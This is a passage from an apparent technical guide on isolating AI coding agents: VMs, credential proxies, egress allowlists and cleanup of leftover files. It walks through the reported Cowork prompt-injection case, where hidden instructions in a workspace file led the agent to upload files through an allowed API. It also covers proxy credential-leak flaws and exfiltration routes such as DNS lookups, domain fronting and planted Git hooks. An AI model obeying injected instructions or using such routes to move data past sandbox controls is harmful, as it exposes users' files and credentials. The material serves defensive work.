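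Even if the hypervisor works perfectly, a VM's guest can get any file in a shared directory that the host's file-sharing process can open. In the running example, the launcher should share `/srv/work/7` and nothing above it, using a file-sharing process that runs as `runner` (UID 991). If someone then shared all of `/srv` by mistake and guest root requested `/srv/agent/token`, the host's kernel would refuse to let that process open the file.

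### When a separate user inside the VM still helps

If a VM serves one job, contains only that job's files and shares only the workspace, a second user account inside it adds little protection. The agent's code can already change everything the job contains, and denying it root makes packages harder to install, so Docker's choice is reasonable in that case.

A second user is useful when the guest contains something that the agent's code should not control, such as Blaxel's supervisor or Cowork's four guest-enforced mechanisms. It also helps when several jobs share a guest. Segarra and colleagues describe cloud providers that put one customer's containers in a single VM to save memory. The hypervisor then separates customers, but only the guest kernel separates each customer's jobs from one another.

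Denying root in the guest can also make the hypervisor harder to attack. Root can normally load its own driver and send malformed requests straight to the virtual devices. An ordinary user has to go through the guest kernel's drivers, so an attacker may first need to exploit a flaw in that kernel. Still, a credential or network rule shouldn't rely on this protection alone.

Abdollahi and colleagues move file and network controls into a second VM so that they don't depend on the agent's guest kernel. Their system, Airlock, gives the agent's VM no usable network or storage device of its own. Each file or network request goes to the Airlock VM, which checks it against the policy, adds any credential it needs and records it. An attacker who controls the agent's guest kernel can still make requests but can't change the policy, read the credentials or alter the log. Because the host may also be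 hostile, Airlock relies on processor features that keep a VM's memory private from the host.

On a development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware, Airlock reduced file-system performance by less than 15%, although small buffered writes had longer delays. Network throughput fell by 51% to 70%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks, but large package downloads would probably be noticeably slower. Airlock also can't detect whether a permitted request serves a harmful purpose.

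### SideKernel and how people run coding agents

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs and asks why more developers don't use one. Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a temporary Linux VM, built on Apple's Virtualization framework, and mounts that folder with write access. Prasakis assumes that a hostile agent has full privileges inside the VM, so a proxy on the Mac holds the agent's login details, and the user must approve any request for a file outside the folder.

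Several of SideKernel's convenience features create new channels to the host. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, so a developer can test a website without setup. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service in the same way. A `save` command inside the guest carries installed packages and settings into later sandboxes, and could presumably carry a malicious change into them too.

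Prasakis ran 23 pass-or-fail feature tests on five sandboxes, covering file sharing, networking and set-up, but did not measure speed or memory use. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel did better on files (8 of 9, against Docker's 6), and Docker did better on networking (5 of 5, against 3). Prasakis wrote the tests and also built one of the products. A pass shows that a feature exists, not that it is easy to use or secure, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. The results may also become outdated quickly. For example, Docker Sandboxes failed the test for copying text from the sandbox to the host, but this is now possible according to Docker's documentation.

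Prasakis's survey gives a rare but rough picture of how people run these agents. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so, including 21 who had never considered it. Prasakis recruited through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He therefore thinks real adoption is probably much lower.

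The survey may also undercount sandbox use, because seven of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share would rise to 33 of 68, or 49%.

The 33 current and former users also reported problems. Eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight struggled with ports or networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. The order could easily change with so few respondents, but these developers would probably benefit more from a ready-made environment than from a VM that starts a second sooner.

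## Keeping credentials and network access on the service's side

Developers who run agents in sandboxes often have to set up their logins again inside them. The quickest fix is to copy a credential into the sandbox, but this gives up much of the protection. Suppose job 7 has to push its repaired code to the project's GitHub repository, and the administrator passes an access token to the container in an environment variable. `runner` still cannot open the file where `svc` keeps the original token, but the agent's code now has a copy. Every process in the container runs as `runner`, so a malicious test can read the variable and use the token.

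File permissions and UIDs control who may open a file, not what a process does with data it already has. A VM has the same limitation. Code that has a token can send it to any outside server it can contact. Even without outside network access, it can print the token, which puts it in the model's next prompt, or write it to a file in the workspace.

Secrets can also spread without an attacker. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that reads a project's `.env` file to find the name of the key it needs to connect a program to an outside service. This also puts the key's value in the model's prompt, and the agent may then copy it into a settings file, a test or a commit. Docker, which sells sandboxes, cites a GitGuardian report that found about 28.65 million new secrets in code pushed to public GitHub repositories in 2025 and a leak rate in AI-assisted code roughly double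 the overall rate. The comparison does not prove that agents caused the difference, because people who use them may also write more programs that need keys.

Keeping a secret under a separate user account inside the sandbox can protect it only if the agent's code cannot become root. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (April 2026) disclosed that code in its default sandboxes could use `sudo` to read an API credential from another process's memory. Sandboxes built without `sudo` or root access were not exposed in this way. If the credential is kept outside the sandbox, its protection does not depend on whether the agent's code can become root.

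### One Git push through a credential proxy

An agent often needs the result of using a credential rather than the credential itself. A proxy outside the sandbox can use it on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a sandbox in the cloud. A push to GitHub goes through these steps:

1. The agent runs `git push` in the sandbox. Git contacts the proxy and logs in with a limited credential made for this purpose.
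2. The proxy verifies the limited credential.
3. The proxy checks the contents of the request, for example that it changes only the branch configured for the session.
4. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

The third step is possible because a Git push begins with a list of the branches to change. The proxy can compare that list with its rule without assessing the code. But it must parse Git's protocol, which makes it more complicated than a proxy that only forwards data.

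An attacker who steals the limited credential cannot log in to GitHub with it, because only the proxy accepts it. But if the proxy forwarded every request, malicious code could still overwrite the main branch without seeing the real token, or push the user's files to another repository that the token can write to. An SSH agent has this weakness because it signs login requests, which don't specify which branch the program will change afterwards.

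The attacker can still push malicious code to the permitted branch. If a build server automatically runs whatever arrives there and holds keys for publishing the product, the attacker's code will run again with more rights than it had in the sandbox. The administrator should therefore require a person to review the branch before any system with credentials runs the code.

Claude Cowork applies a similar idea to the user's login. According to Anthropic, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain (the operating system's password store), and the VM receives a token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session. Revoking this token does not affect the user's own credentials.

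A credential proxy protects a key only if the key does not enter the sandbox by another route. Docker Sandboxes already had such a proxy when Docker added SSH access in July 2026. Five days later, Docker had to stop SSH sessions from copying variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the user's computer into the sandbox by default, according to its release notes (Docker, 2026). An administrator can look for mistakes like this by listing the environment variables and credential files inside a running sandbox.

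### Forcing traffic through the proxy

The proxy can enforce rules on network traffic only if the code has no way around it. Claude Code's local sandbox has a single route to the internet, a socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. The running example could work the same way. The launcher would still start job 7's container without a network, but it would also bind-mount one socket file into it. Programs in the container can use the socket without a network connection because it is a file.

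Suppose the agent runs `pip`, Python's package installer, in the container. `pip` needs a network address, so it connects to 127.0.0.1, where a small relay program passes its data to the socket. `pip` then gives the proxy the name of the host it is trying to reach. The proxy checks this name against the egress allowlist, the list of destinations that sandboxed code may contact. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the host's address, opens the connection and passes data in both directions. Otherwise, it refuses the connection.

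`pip` reads the relay's address from environment variables. A program that ignores those variables has no connection, whereas in Codex's first Windows sandbox it could still reach the network. A firewall rule that blocks `runner` could be a second barrier if someone mistakenly started the container with network access.

The proxy should also be the only program that looks up host names, because a lookup can carry data to whoever runs the server that answers it. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records a flaw in Docker Sandboxes in which the egress allowlist covered web traffic but not these lookups. In the running example, the container has no connection it could use to look up names itself.

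A socket file can also be restricted to one account, whereas any local account can connect to a port on 127.0.0.1 on the host. Until August 2026, other users of a shared computer could send traffic through Docker's local proxy to the company proxy behind it. In November, Docker (2026) also moved the connection for fetching an agent's Git changes from an open local port to a socket restricted to the user's own account. In the running example, each job can have its own socket, mounted only in that job's container. The proxy can then identify which job is making a request by the socket it uses, so the container needs no limited credential.

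The proxy has to interpret data from hostile code. If it ran as `svc`, a bug in it could expose everything that `svc` can read. Running it under a separate account with access only to the credentials it attaches would reduce the damage, but would add an account to maintain.

File restrictions also help enforce the network rules. If sandboxed code can change `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a shell, it can make a program run later with the user's normal network access. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code therefore says a sandbox needs both file and network isolation.

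According to the same documentation, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while its tool for fetching web pages follows separate allow and deny rules, so the proxy does not cover those fetches. If a command prints a secret, the model could follow an injected instruction to put that secret in the URL of a page it fetches. An administrator who writes a short allowlist for the sandbox should therefore apply similar limits to the service's own web tools.

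Claude Code can also prompt the user when a host is not on the list. The user can refuse, allow the connection once or add the host permanently. This is convenient on a laptop, where nobody can list every destination in advance, but users tire of these prompts, as they do of other approval prompts, and review them less carefully. Administrators can make Claude Code block unlisted hosts without prompting, which is better for a service that runs unattended.

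### What a proxy cannot see without decrypting

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, and Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt it. When a command connects to `github.com`, the proxy can determine the host name, the time and the amount of data, but not which repository or account the command is using, or whether it is downloading a public library or uploading the user's files. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leave the sandbox.

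The host name is also unreliable because the sandboxed program supplies it. Domain fronting works because many websites share a large hosting company's servers. The program names an allowed site where the proxy can see it and a different site inside the encrypted request. If the servers follow the second name, the connection reaches a site that is not on the allowlist.

Some filters also read the server name in the first message of a TLS connection, which has traditionally been unencrypted. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides this name. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an observer may then learn that a user has connected to a site hosted by Cloudflare, but not which one. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added the feature in April 2026. Encrypted Client Hello protects users' privacy, but as more programs adopt it, filters that rely on the server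 name will probably become less useful.

For stronger control, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts the traffic. The sandbox's encrypted connection runs to the proxy, which examines the request and sends it to the destination over a second encrypted connection. The administrator has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept it in place of the destination's certificate. The proxy can then apply rules based on the URL path, the type of request and the credential in it.

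Decryption also makes the proxy a more valuable target, because the proxy can read every password and file that passes through it. Some programs accept only their own service's certificate and will fail, and others have trouble with particular proxies. Docker's release notes for November 2026 include a fix for failed connections through decrypting proxies from Zscaler, Palo Alto and F5, and a new setting for networks whose proxies cannot handle a newer form of encryption. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a service that connects to few destinations than for a developer who uses many tools.

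### Files that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork needed to contact `api.anthropic.com` to work, so its allowlist included that address. Anthropic received a report that an attacker could use the address to steal files. In the reported attack, the attacker placed a file in the user's workspace with hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's Files API. The proxy checked only the destination, which was allowed, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

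Keeping the user's credentials outside the VM did not help in this case, because the attacker had supplied another credential. Isolating the VM did not help either, because the agent was allowed to read the files and the VM was allowed to contact the server.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the VM that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests with the session token issued to that VM, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because its servers cannot tell whether a request came from Cowork or from any other customer's program.

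That explains why the check could not run on Anthropic's servers. But a proxy on the user's computer, outside the VM, could presumably also tell which VM had sent a request, and an attacker with root in the VM could not switch the proxy off. In the running example, the check belongs in the proxy outside the container.

The same problem can arise when a proxy attaches its own credential. stack.watch's list of published vulnerabilities, *Docker Sandboxes* (2026), includes an October 2026 vulnerability in which Docker's proxy could forward a credential supplied by the sandboxed code alongside the real one. Some services might then accept the request for the attacker's account. A proxy should therefore remove every credential it did not issue before adding the right one.

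When a user logs in to a service from inside the sandbox, the service replies with new tokens, which the proxy also has to replace with stand-in values. According to stack.watch, another flaw disclosed the same day could let the real tokens through because two parts of Docker's software compared host names differently.

### An allowlist entry as a grant of functions

After the Cowork case, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as granting every function the sandbox can reach at that destination. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could answer questions had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

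An attacker can use any site on the allowlist to get data out of the sandbox if they can create an account there and read what the agent sends. For example, an administrator may allow a code-hosting site so that the agent can download libraries, but the site may also accept new repositories, comments and file uploads. A package registry lets people publish packages as well as install them.

For job 7, the administrator could instead write rules that combine the destination, the permitted action and the credential:

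| Destination | Permitted action | Credential attached by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The project's repository on GitHub | Fetch code, or push to the branch `agent/7` | GitHub token limited to this repository |
| The organisation's package proxy | Download packages | None |
| Any other destination | None | None |

The rules should be in a file that only root can edit, like the launcher's settings. The limit on the GitHub token still applies if the proxy's check fails. Even so, the proxy cannot check whether code pushed to `agent/7` is good, or whether it contains a secret copied from the workspace. If the repository is public, anyone could read that secret.

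Anthropic also concludes from the case that custom components should be distrusted, since its hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp were dependable while the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is good advice for code that interprets network protocols, because established software has had more testing. But it would not have prevented the Cowork leak, because the proxy correctly applied a rule that allowed too much. An established proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through.

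### Docker's credential proxy and CVE-2026-136998

In the running example, `svc` contacts the model from outside the container, so the agent's code does not need the model token. Docker Sandboxes instead put the whole coding agent inside the VM, and most agents need an API key to contact their model provider. Docker keeps the key on the host and gives the sandbox a stand-in value. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host has to decrypt it to replace the stand-in value in the header with the real key.

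According to Docker's *Credentials*, the user supplies the credential value, while the built-in agent definition or a kit specifies which requests the proxy changes and which header it puts the value in. A kit is a package that defines an agent's environment or adds tools and settings to it. Other people can write and update kits, so a kit's author helps decide where the user's key goes.

A vulnerability in how Docker checked those decisions, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found it. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report based on BleepingComputer's coverage, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key when a developer approved a kit. On later runs, it checked only that the developer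 had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and not that the destination was still one of those domains.

If the kit's author, or someone who had taken over the kit, changed the destination in an update, the proxy could send the real key there without asking the developer again. The key would never enter the VM, and the attacker would not need to escape from it, because the proxy already had legitimate access to the key.

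The flaw affected 13 built-in services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. An attacker could use a stolen model key to run up charges on the victim's account, or a stolen GitHub token might expose private code, depending on its permissions. PCQuest says the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. The absence of reports is weak reassurance, however. According to IT之家, the log would have shown only an ordinary allowed connection, without recording that the proxy had added a key.

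Version 0.55.0 allows credentials to be sent only to destinations that the developer approved. API keys and OAuth, a common system for logging in to one service through another, have separate approvals. If a credential has no approved destination, the proxy treats it as missing. Docker had introduced a similar rule for users' custom secrets on 3 November, when it stopped using those that did not name their destination hosts.

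The approval should therefore cover the credential and its destination together, and a change to either should require a new approval. The proxy should check the approval each time it attaches a key, and record which credential it attached and where it sent it, but not the credential's value. Upgrading does not disable a stolen key. PCQuest advises users of affected versions to review their third-party kits after upgrading, replace any keys that may have leaked and look for unexpected charges or activity.

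### When the package proxy becomes the way out

Agents often need new packages during a job. Many organisations provide a package proxy, a server that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies for internal use. The egress allowlist can then contain this one internal server instead of several public sites. But the proxy is connected to the internet, and it may hold passwords for private registries and have access to other internal machines. An attacker who takes over the proxy gains whatever access and passwords it has, even if the container's boundary is intact.

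In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the compromised component was a package proxy on the allowlist.

An administrator can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent's code can request from the package proxy. Installing packages normally requires only reading package lists and downloading files, so the sandbox does not need the pages for uploading packages, managing accounts or adding registries, any of which may contain a flaw. In the running example, the proxy behind job 7's socket can decrypt requests to the package proxy and forward only downloads from the necessary addresses. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in the download function, but would have much less code to attack.

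Download requests can also carry information out. If the package proxy looks up every unrecognised package name in a public registry, code in the container can leak a secret by requesting a series of invented names that encode it. An administrator worried about this can restrict the proxy to an approved list of packages, but the agent will then fail whenever it needs a package that isn't on the list.

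The package proxy should be able to connect only to the registries it copies from. If it could also reach databases, build servers or the service process, an attacker who controlled the proxy could attack those next. The proxy should also run under its own account, with credentials that can only read packages. If those credentials also allowed publishing, an attacker who stole them could put malicious code into packages that the organisation's developers install.

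These restrictions make monitoring easier. An agent's commands vary from job to job, so unusual behaviour is hard to recognise, but a package proxy should do much the same thing every day. A connection to an unfamiliar host, a new process or a sudden increase in outgoing data should trigger an alert. These records, like the service's log, should be copied to a separate machine. Logging alone does not stop a leak that uses permitted requests. Anthropic notes that when an injected instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

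Finally, administrators should protect every internal service that the sandbox can contact as if it were on the public internet. Each service needs prompt security updates and a login for anything beyond public data, even if only the organisation's own machines can connect to it. Job 7 runs inside the organisation's network, but an outsider may have written the code it executes. Anthropic similarly says that developers whose programs listen for local connections on a user's computer should not trust those connections merely because they seem local.

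## File ownership and cleanup after a run

When job 7 ends, its files stay in `/srv/work/7` until something removes them. Removal often fails because code in a container can create files owned by root or by a UID in `runner`'s subordinate range, which an ordinary account such as `svc` may not have permission to delete. In *Work folder is not being cleaned*, a user of Octopus Deploy, a tool for releasing software, describes disks that kept filling up because containers left root-owned files behind. Red Hat's *File ownership issue when using non-root user on node* records a server that failed to reboot because it could not delete such files.

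### Why `svc` can delete some files and not others

Whether `svc` can delete a file depends on the rights `svc` has over the containing directory, not on the file's own permissions. A directory is a list of names, and deleting a file removes a name from that list, as the Linux manual page *unlink(2)* explains.

Suppose the administrator creates `/srv/out/7` for test reports, makes `svc` its owner and lets everyone write to it. If `runner` starts a rootless container, a program with UID 1000 inside it has UID 100999 on the host, so the files it creates belong to UID 100999.

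| Item in `/srv/out/7` | Owner | Mode | Can `svc` delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report.xml` | 100999 | 600 | Yes, although `svc` cannot read it |
| `tmp`, an empty directory | 100999 | 755 | Yes |
| `cache`, a directory containing `a.pyc` | 100999 | 755 | No |

Linux removes a directory only when it is empty. To empty `cache`, `svc` would have to delete `a.pyc`, which requires write permission on `cache`, and mode 755 gives that only to the owner. `rm -rf` therefore reports "Permission denied" and leaves `cache` behind. `svc` can rename `cache` within `/srv/out/7` to get it out of the next job's way, but its files still take up space.

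The sticky bit would stop one job's account from deleting another's reports in a shared directory. It would not stop `svc` from deleting reports in `/srv/out/7`, because `svc` owns that directory and the sticky bit exempts the directory's owner. `svc` cannot delete anything in the workspace, `/srv/work/7`, because it has no write permission there.

### Jobs that fail on the second run

This problem often occurs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running builds and tests automatically, when organisations use their own machines. The program that runs the jobs is called a runner and is unrelated to the user `runner`. Bos's *Cleaning up files changed by a GitHub Action* describes a job whose container runs as root. The job downloads the project, which creates a `.git` directory owned by root, and completes normally. The next job for the same repository tries to clear the workspace under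 the runner's ordinary account and fails with a permission error.

abeche, in *GitHub-actions sonarqube-scan-action failing with local runners*, reports the same pattern with a code scanner and quotes GitHub's rule that such container steps must run as root, because another user could not access the workspace. Root avoids the writing problem but causes the deletion problem. GitHub's own answer, according to Bos, is to run the runner program as root too, which most people he talks to reject. In the running example that would mean running `svc` as root, and a bug in the service would then expose the whole host.

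A mismatch in file ownership can also stop the agent from writing. In *Sandbox in Dev Container*, a 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user's agent could not write to a file in its own workspace while the editor was running in a development container on a Mac. According to a reply, the write failed because Cursor's sandbox cannot override file ownership, so it can write only to files that belong to its own user. The reply suggested changing the owner of the workspace or running build commands outside the sandbox, though the second option would have removed the sandbox's protection for those commands.

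The user's tests cast doubt on the diagnosis. The sandboxed process and the files appeared to have the same owner, and the agent could create directories and empty files but could not write text to the files. The same commands worked in `/tmp`. The workspace, unlike `/tmp`, was on `fakeowner`, a file system Docker Desktop uses to share a Mac's files with containers. The user suspected a conflict between this file system and the sandbox, but nobody in the thread established the cause. An administrator who sees "Permission denied" should therefore check the mount type as well as the UIDs before changing owners or switching off the sandbox.

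### What each remedy costs in isolation

The simplest remedy is to make the UIDs match. OpenHands' *Docker Runtime*, which documents an older version of the coding agent, tells users to set `SANDBOX_USER_ID` to their own UID so that the agent doesn't leave root-owned files in the workspace. It also warns that nothing stops the agent from deleting or changing any mounted file. Matching UIDs suits a developer who wants to edit the agent's files, but it gives the agent's code the developer's rights over everything mounted in the container, and the code keeps those rights if it escapes from an ordinary container. In the running example, the agent's code should use the UID of `runner`. Using `svc` would make cleanup easy, but an accidental mount of `/srv/agent` would then expose the token.

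A shared group keeps the UIDs separate. The administrator can create a group `jobs` containing only `svc` and `runner`, give it group ownership of the workspace, and set the directory's set-group-ID bit so that new files inherit the group. New directories usually aren't group-writable, so the administrator also has to change the default permissions or attach an ACL that new files inherit. The group must not own anything else. Adding `runner` to the existing group `svc` would be quicker but would give it access to the token. Rootless containers complicate this further because they drop a user's additional groups by default, as Red Hat explains.

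Shared groups and ACLs solve the problem for ordinary programs but not for hostile ones, because the owner of a directory can change its mode to 700 at any time and lock `svc` out again. A service that must clean up after any job needs a method that doesn't depend on permissions the agent's code can change.

An ID-mapped mount translates file owners at one mount point. For job 7, the administrator could map UID 991 on the disk to UID 100999 in the mount, with a similar mapping for the groups. When container UID 1000 writes a file through this mount, the kernel records `runner` as the owner, and `runner` can later delete the file by its ordinary path. The older method is to change the owner of every file in turn, which Brauner (2025), in *Idmapped Mounts*, says wastes space and slows container startup. According to *mount_setattr(2)*, an ID-mapped mount changes the apparent ownership of any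 number of files with one system call, and the change lasts only as long as the mount.

The feature requires Linux 5.12 or later and a file system that supports it, such as ext4 or XFS. It also requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace where the file system was mounted, which for the host's own disk means root privileges on the host. A rootless launcher therefore cannot set up the mount. A root program would have to set it up for each job, but it would need only the job number and would not have to open any of the agent's files.

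#### Deleting from inside the user namespace

`runner` can delete the files of UID 100999 without root on the host by entering a user namespace with the same UID mapping as the one in which they were created. In *Why can’t I delete storage files created by non-root Podman?*, Walsh (2018) describes running `rm -rf` on his container storage and getting permission errors. He then ran `buildah unshare`, which put him in such a namespace without starting a container. He was root there, with power over every mapped UID, and the same `rm -rf` succeeded.

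With this method, a wrong path could delete job 8's workspace, because `runner`'s UID range covers every job and the command changes the user's identity but leaves the host's file tree visible. It is safer for the launcher to start a short-lived cleaning container from a trusted image, with no network and only `/srv/work/7` mounted, and delete the directory's contents as container root. Inside that container, a link to `/srv/work/8` would not reach job 8's files. The launcher should not reuse job 7's container, because the agent's code may have replaced `rm`.

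Combining remedies can cause new failures. If the files belong to the shared group `jobs`, which has no mapping in the namespace, container root's capabilities don't apply to them. The cleanup program would then have to switch to the UID that owns each file.

#### Copying files and throwing storage away

Another option is to share no directory. The launcher copies the project into the sandbox's own storage and copies the results back when the job ends. The program that makes the copy owns the new files, so no ownership mismatch arises on the host. Docker Sandboxes has a similar mode with no shared project directory, available since version 0.42.0 according to Docker's *Architecture*. The repository stays inside the sandbox, and the agent pushes its branch to a Git server for review, as Docker's *Workflow patterns* describes.

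Copying takes time and disk space, and the program that unpacks the results has to handle hostile data. An archive can contain symbolic links, set-user-ID programs or file names that lead outside the destination. The launcher should unpack it as `runner` in an empty directory and ignore the owners and special permission bits stored in the archive. If `svc` unpacked it, a mistake could overwrite the service's own files.

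If a job runs on a disposable disk, its files don't have to be deleted individually. A VM's disk is usually a single file on the host, and anyone who can write to the directory containing it can delete the whole disk at once, whatever UIDs the guest used. Giving the disk a fixed size also keeps a job from filling the host's disk. A temporary volume may still need its files deleted one at a time. This happened in Red Hat's reboot case because the files were in an `emptyDir`, a temporary volume that is normally just a directory on the server.

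For the running example, the cleaning container is probably the best choice, because it needs no new privilege and works even when the code is hostile. A disposable disk is better when the jobs come from strangers and the administrator can provide a VM for each job.

### Cleanup helpers that run as root

If jobs run under Docker's root daemon without a user namespace, their leftover files may belong to the host's root user, and `runner` cannot remove them. Many administrators add a small helper that deletes files as root. For runners that must keep running between jobs, Bos prefers a script that GitHub's runner program starts after each job. The script launches a container that mounts the workspace and empties it as root. This is safer than running `rm` as root on the host, because the container can access only the workspace. But the account that runs the script needs access to the Docker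 daemon, which amounts to root access on the host.

A cleanup helper that runs as root is dangerous when untrusted code can influence which paths it deletes. File permissions don't stop root from deleting the wrong files, so the helper's own checks have to protect the service's token, other jobs' files and the operating system.

Symbolic links are the usual way to misdirect such a helper, and the danger comes from a link in the middle of a path. If `/srv/work/7/cache` is a link to `/srv/agent` and the helper deletes `/srv/work/7/cache/token`, the kernel follows `cache` to `/srv/agent` and deletes the service's token. Deleting `cache` itself removes only the link. *unlink(3p)*, the POSIX manual page, requires the system call to leave the link's target alone.

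A helper that accepts a list of files from the job can easily delete a file through a link by mistake. A helper that finds the files itself can make the same mistake if a process from the job is still running. For example, the helper checks that `cache` is a real directory, the process replaces it with a link, and the helper then deletes a file through the link. Resolving all links before the check doesn't help, because the process makes the change after the check.

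A helper that changes the owner of files is even more dangerous. The ordinary system call for this, `chown`, also follows a symbolic link at the end of a path, so a helper meant to return files to `runner` could give it the token. Hard links are also a problem because changing the owner through one of a file's names changes it under all of them, whereas deleting a hard link removes only that name.

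The administrator can confine a root helper to one directory with these measures:

1. The helper accepts only a job number and builds the path itself. Because only root can write to `/srv/work`, the agent's code cannot replace `/srv/work/7` with a link.
2. The launcher ends all of the job's processes before the helper starts, so nothing can change the files during the cleanup.
3. The helper opens each directory from its parent, refuses links, and deletes one name at a time with `unlinkat`. This system call looks up a name relative to a directory that is already open, so no link can redirect it. If the helper passed a full path, the call would ignore the open directory. Recent versions of GNU `rm` walk directories in this way, so calling `rm` is probably safer than writing new code.
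4. The helper runs in its own mount namespace, where it sees only that job's directory. It has no network and keeps only the capabilities for ignoring file permissions and for deleting other users' files in sticky directories.

Linux also has a mount option that stops the kernel from following any symbolic link (symlink) on that mount. It suits the helper's mount of the workspace but not the agent's, because Python environments and many JavaScript projects rely on symlinks.

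The helper can still fail. Even root cannot delete a file marked immutable or a directory in use as a mount point, and a job may have created millions of files to slow the cleanup. The launcher should treat an incomplete cleanup as an error and stop using that directory. Otherwise, the next job would start with files that an attacker may have left on purpose.

### Processes, volumes and identifiers that remain

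A deleted file keeps taking up disk space until every process that has it open closes it (*unlink(2)*). A background process left running after a job can therefore keep reading a deleted file, and the disk can stay full even though the directory is empty.

Ending the job means killing its background processes as well as `pytest`, but killing everything that runs as `runner` would also end job 8 and the launcher. The launcher can target only the job's processes by using a kernel control group, because each new process starts in its parent's group. Since Linux 5.14, writing `1` to the group's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the group and its subgroups. Stopping the job's container normally has the same effect, because the kernel ends all processes in a container when its first process ends. Stopping only the client program that sent a command into the container may leave the command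 running.

A stopped container keeps its changed files on disk, including any secrets the job wrote, until someone removes the container. Named volumes remain even after that. Settings can also persist. A January 2026 copy of Docker's *Advanced configurations* explains that Docker reused one sandbox for each workspace and that an existing sandbox ignored later changes to environment variables and mounts. A token passed when the sandbox was created would probably have stayed there until the user removed the sandbox, even if they left the token out of later commands.

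Removing a sandbox doesn't undo the changes it made to shared files. By default, Docker Sandboxes gives supported agents write access to a store of skills (instructions and scripts for particular tasks) on the host. Docker notes that changes there can become visible to agents in other sandboxes. An attacker who alters a skill during one job could influence later jobs, so a service that runs code for several people should turn off this sharing.

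#### Old files and new users

If an administrator deletes an account with UID 992 and later reuses the number for a new account, the new user owns every file the old user left behind. Podman's `auto` mode, which gives each container its own set of UIDs, carries a similar risk when it reuses a set after the first container is gone. Red Hat's *Understanding user namespaces with rootless containers* warns against giving different users overlapping UID ranges, and reuse gives them the same UIDs one after the other. The administrator should either search for files owned by the old UIDs before reusing those UIDs, or prevent jobs from accessing each other's files.

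Root-owned files can't pass to a new user in this way, but they can sometimes give an attacker root's rights. Winterle (2025), in *Self Hosted Docker Runner created root owned tmp files*, reports that a build runner for Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, left such files in the host's `/tmp`, and fears that an attacker could run a leftover script as root. An ordinary script runs with the rights of whoever starts it, even if root owns it. The danger is real if the file is a compiled program with the set-user-ID bit, or if a task running as root later executes the script. Mounting the workspace with the `nosuid` option removes the first risk.

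On Windows, a run can leave entries in ACLs. In *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reports that each session left SIDs that no longer matched any account or AppContainer. After a while, the agent's sandboxed terminal could not run even `echo`, and other programs such as Discord stopped starting. The user wrote a script to remove the entries, which helped until they built up again. Another user with a similar error had to reset the ACLs and reinstall Antigravity before the terminal "eventually" worked.

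These reports show that leftover ACL entries exist, but not that they caused the failures. An entry for an identity that no longer exists normally affects nobody, so the entries may be a symptom of another fault in how the sandbox changes permissions. They are also less likely than leftover Linux UIDs to give a new user access, because Windows does not reuse a deleted user's SID. AppContainer SIDs are an exception because Windows derives them from a name, so a new container with the same name gets the same SID. A sandbox that edits ACLs should keep a list of its changes so that it can undo them, even after a crash.

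### Leftover Git hooks and configuration

Cleanup matters most when a more privileged program later uses the files. Suppose job 7 ends and `svc` runs `git commit` in `/srv/work/7` to save the result. Git then runs any executable commit hook in `.git/hooks` as `svc`. If the agent's code planted the hook, the hook can read the token without exploiting a flaw in Linux, the container or Git. Deleting the hooks first is not enough, because `.git/config` can also name programs for Git to run. Git runs some of these even during commands that seem only to read, such as `git status`. Codex makes `.git` read-only to its sandboxed commands for this reason.

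Since 2022, Git has by default refused to work in a repository that belongs to another user. In the running example, this check would protect `svc`, because `runner` owns the repository. An administrator who sees Git's error may fix it by making `svc` the owner of the files or by listing the directory as safe in Git's settings, but either change removes the protection. The ownership mismatch makes cleanup harder, but it also marks files that `svc` should not trust.

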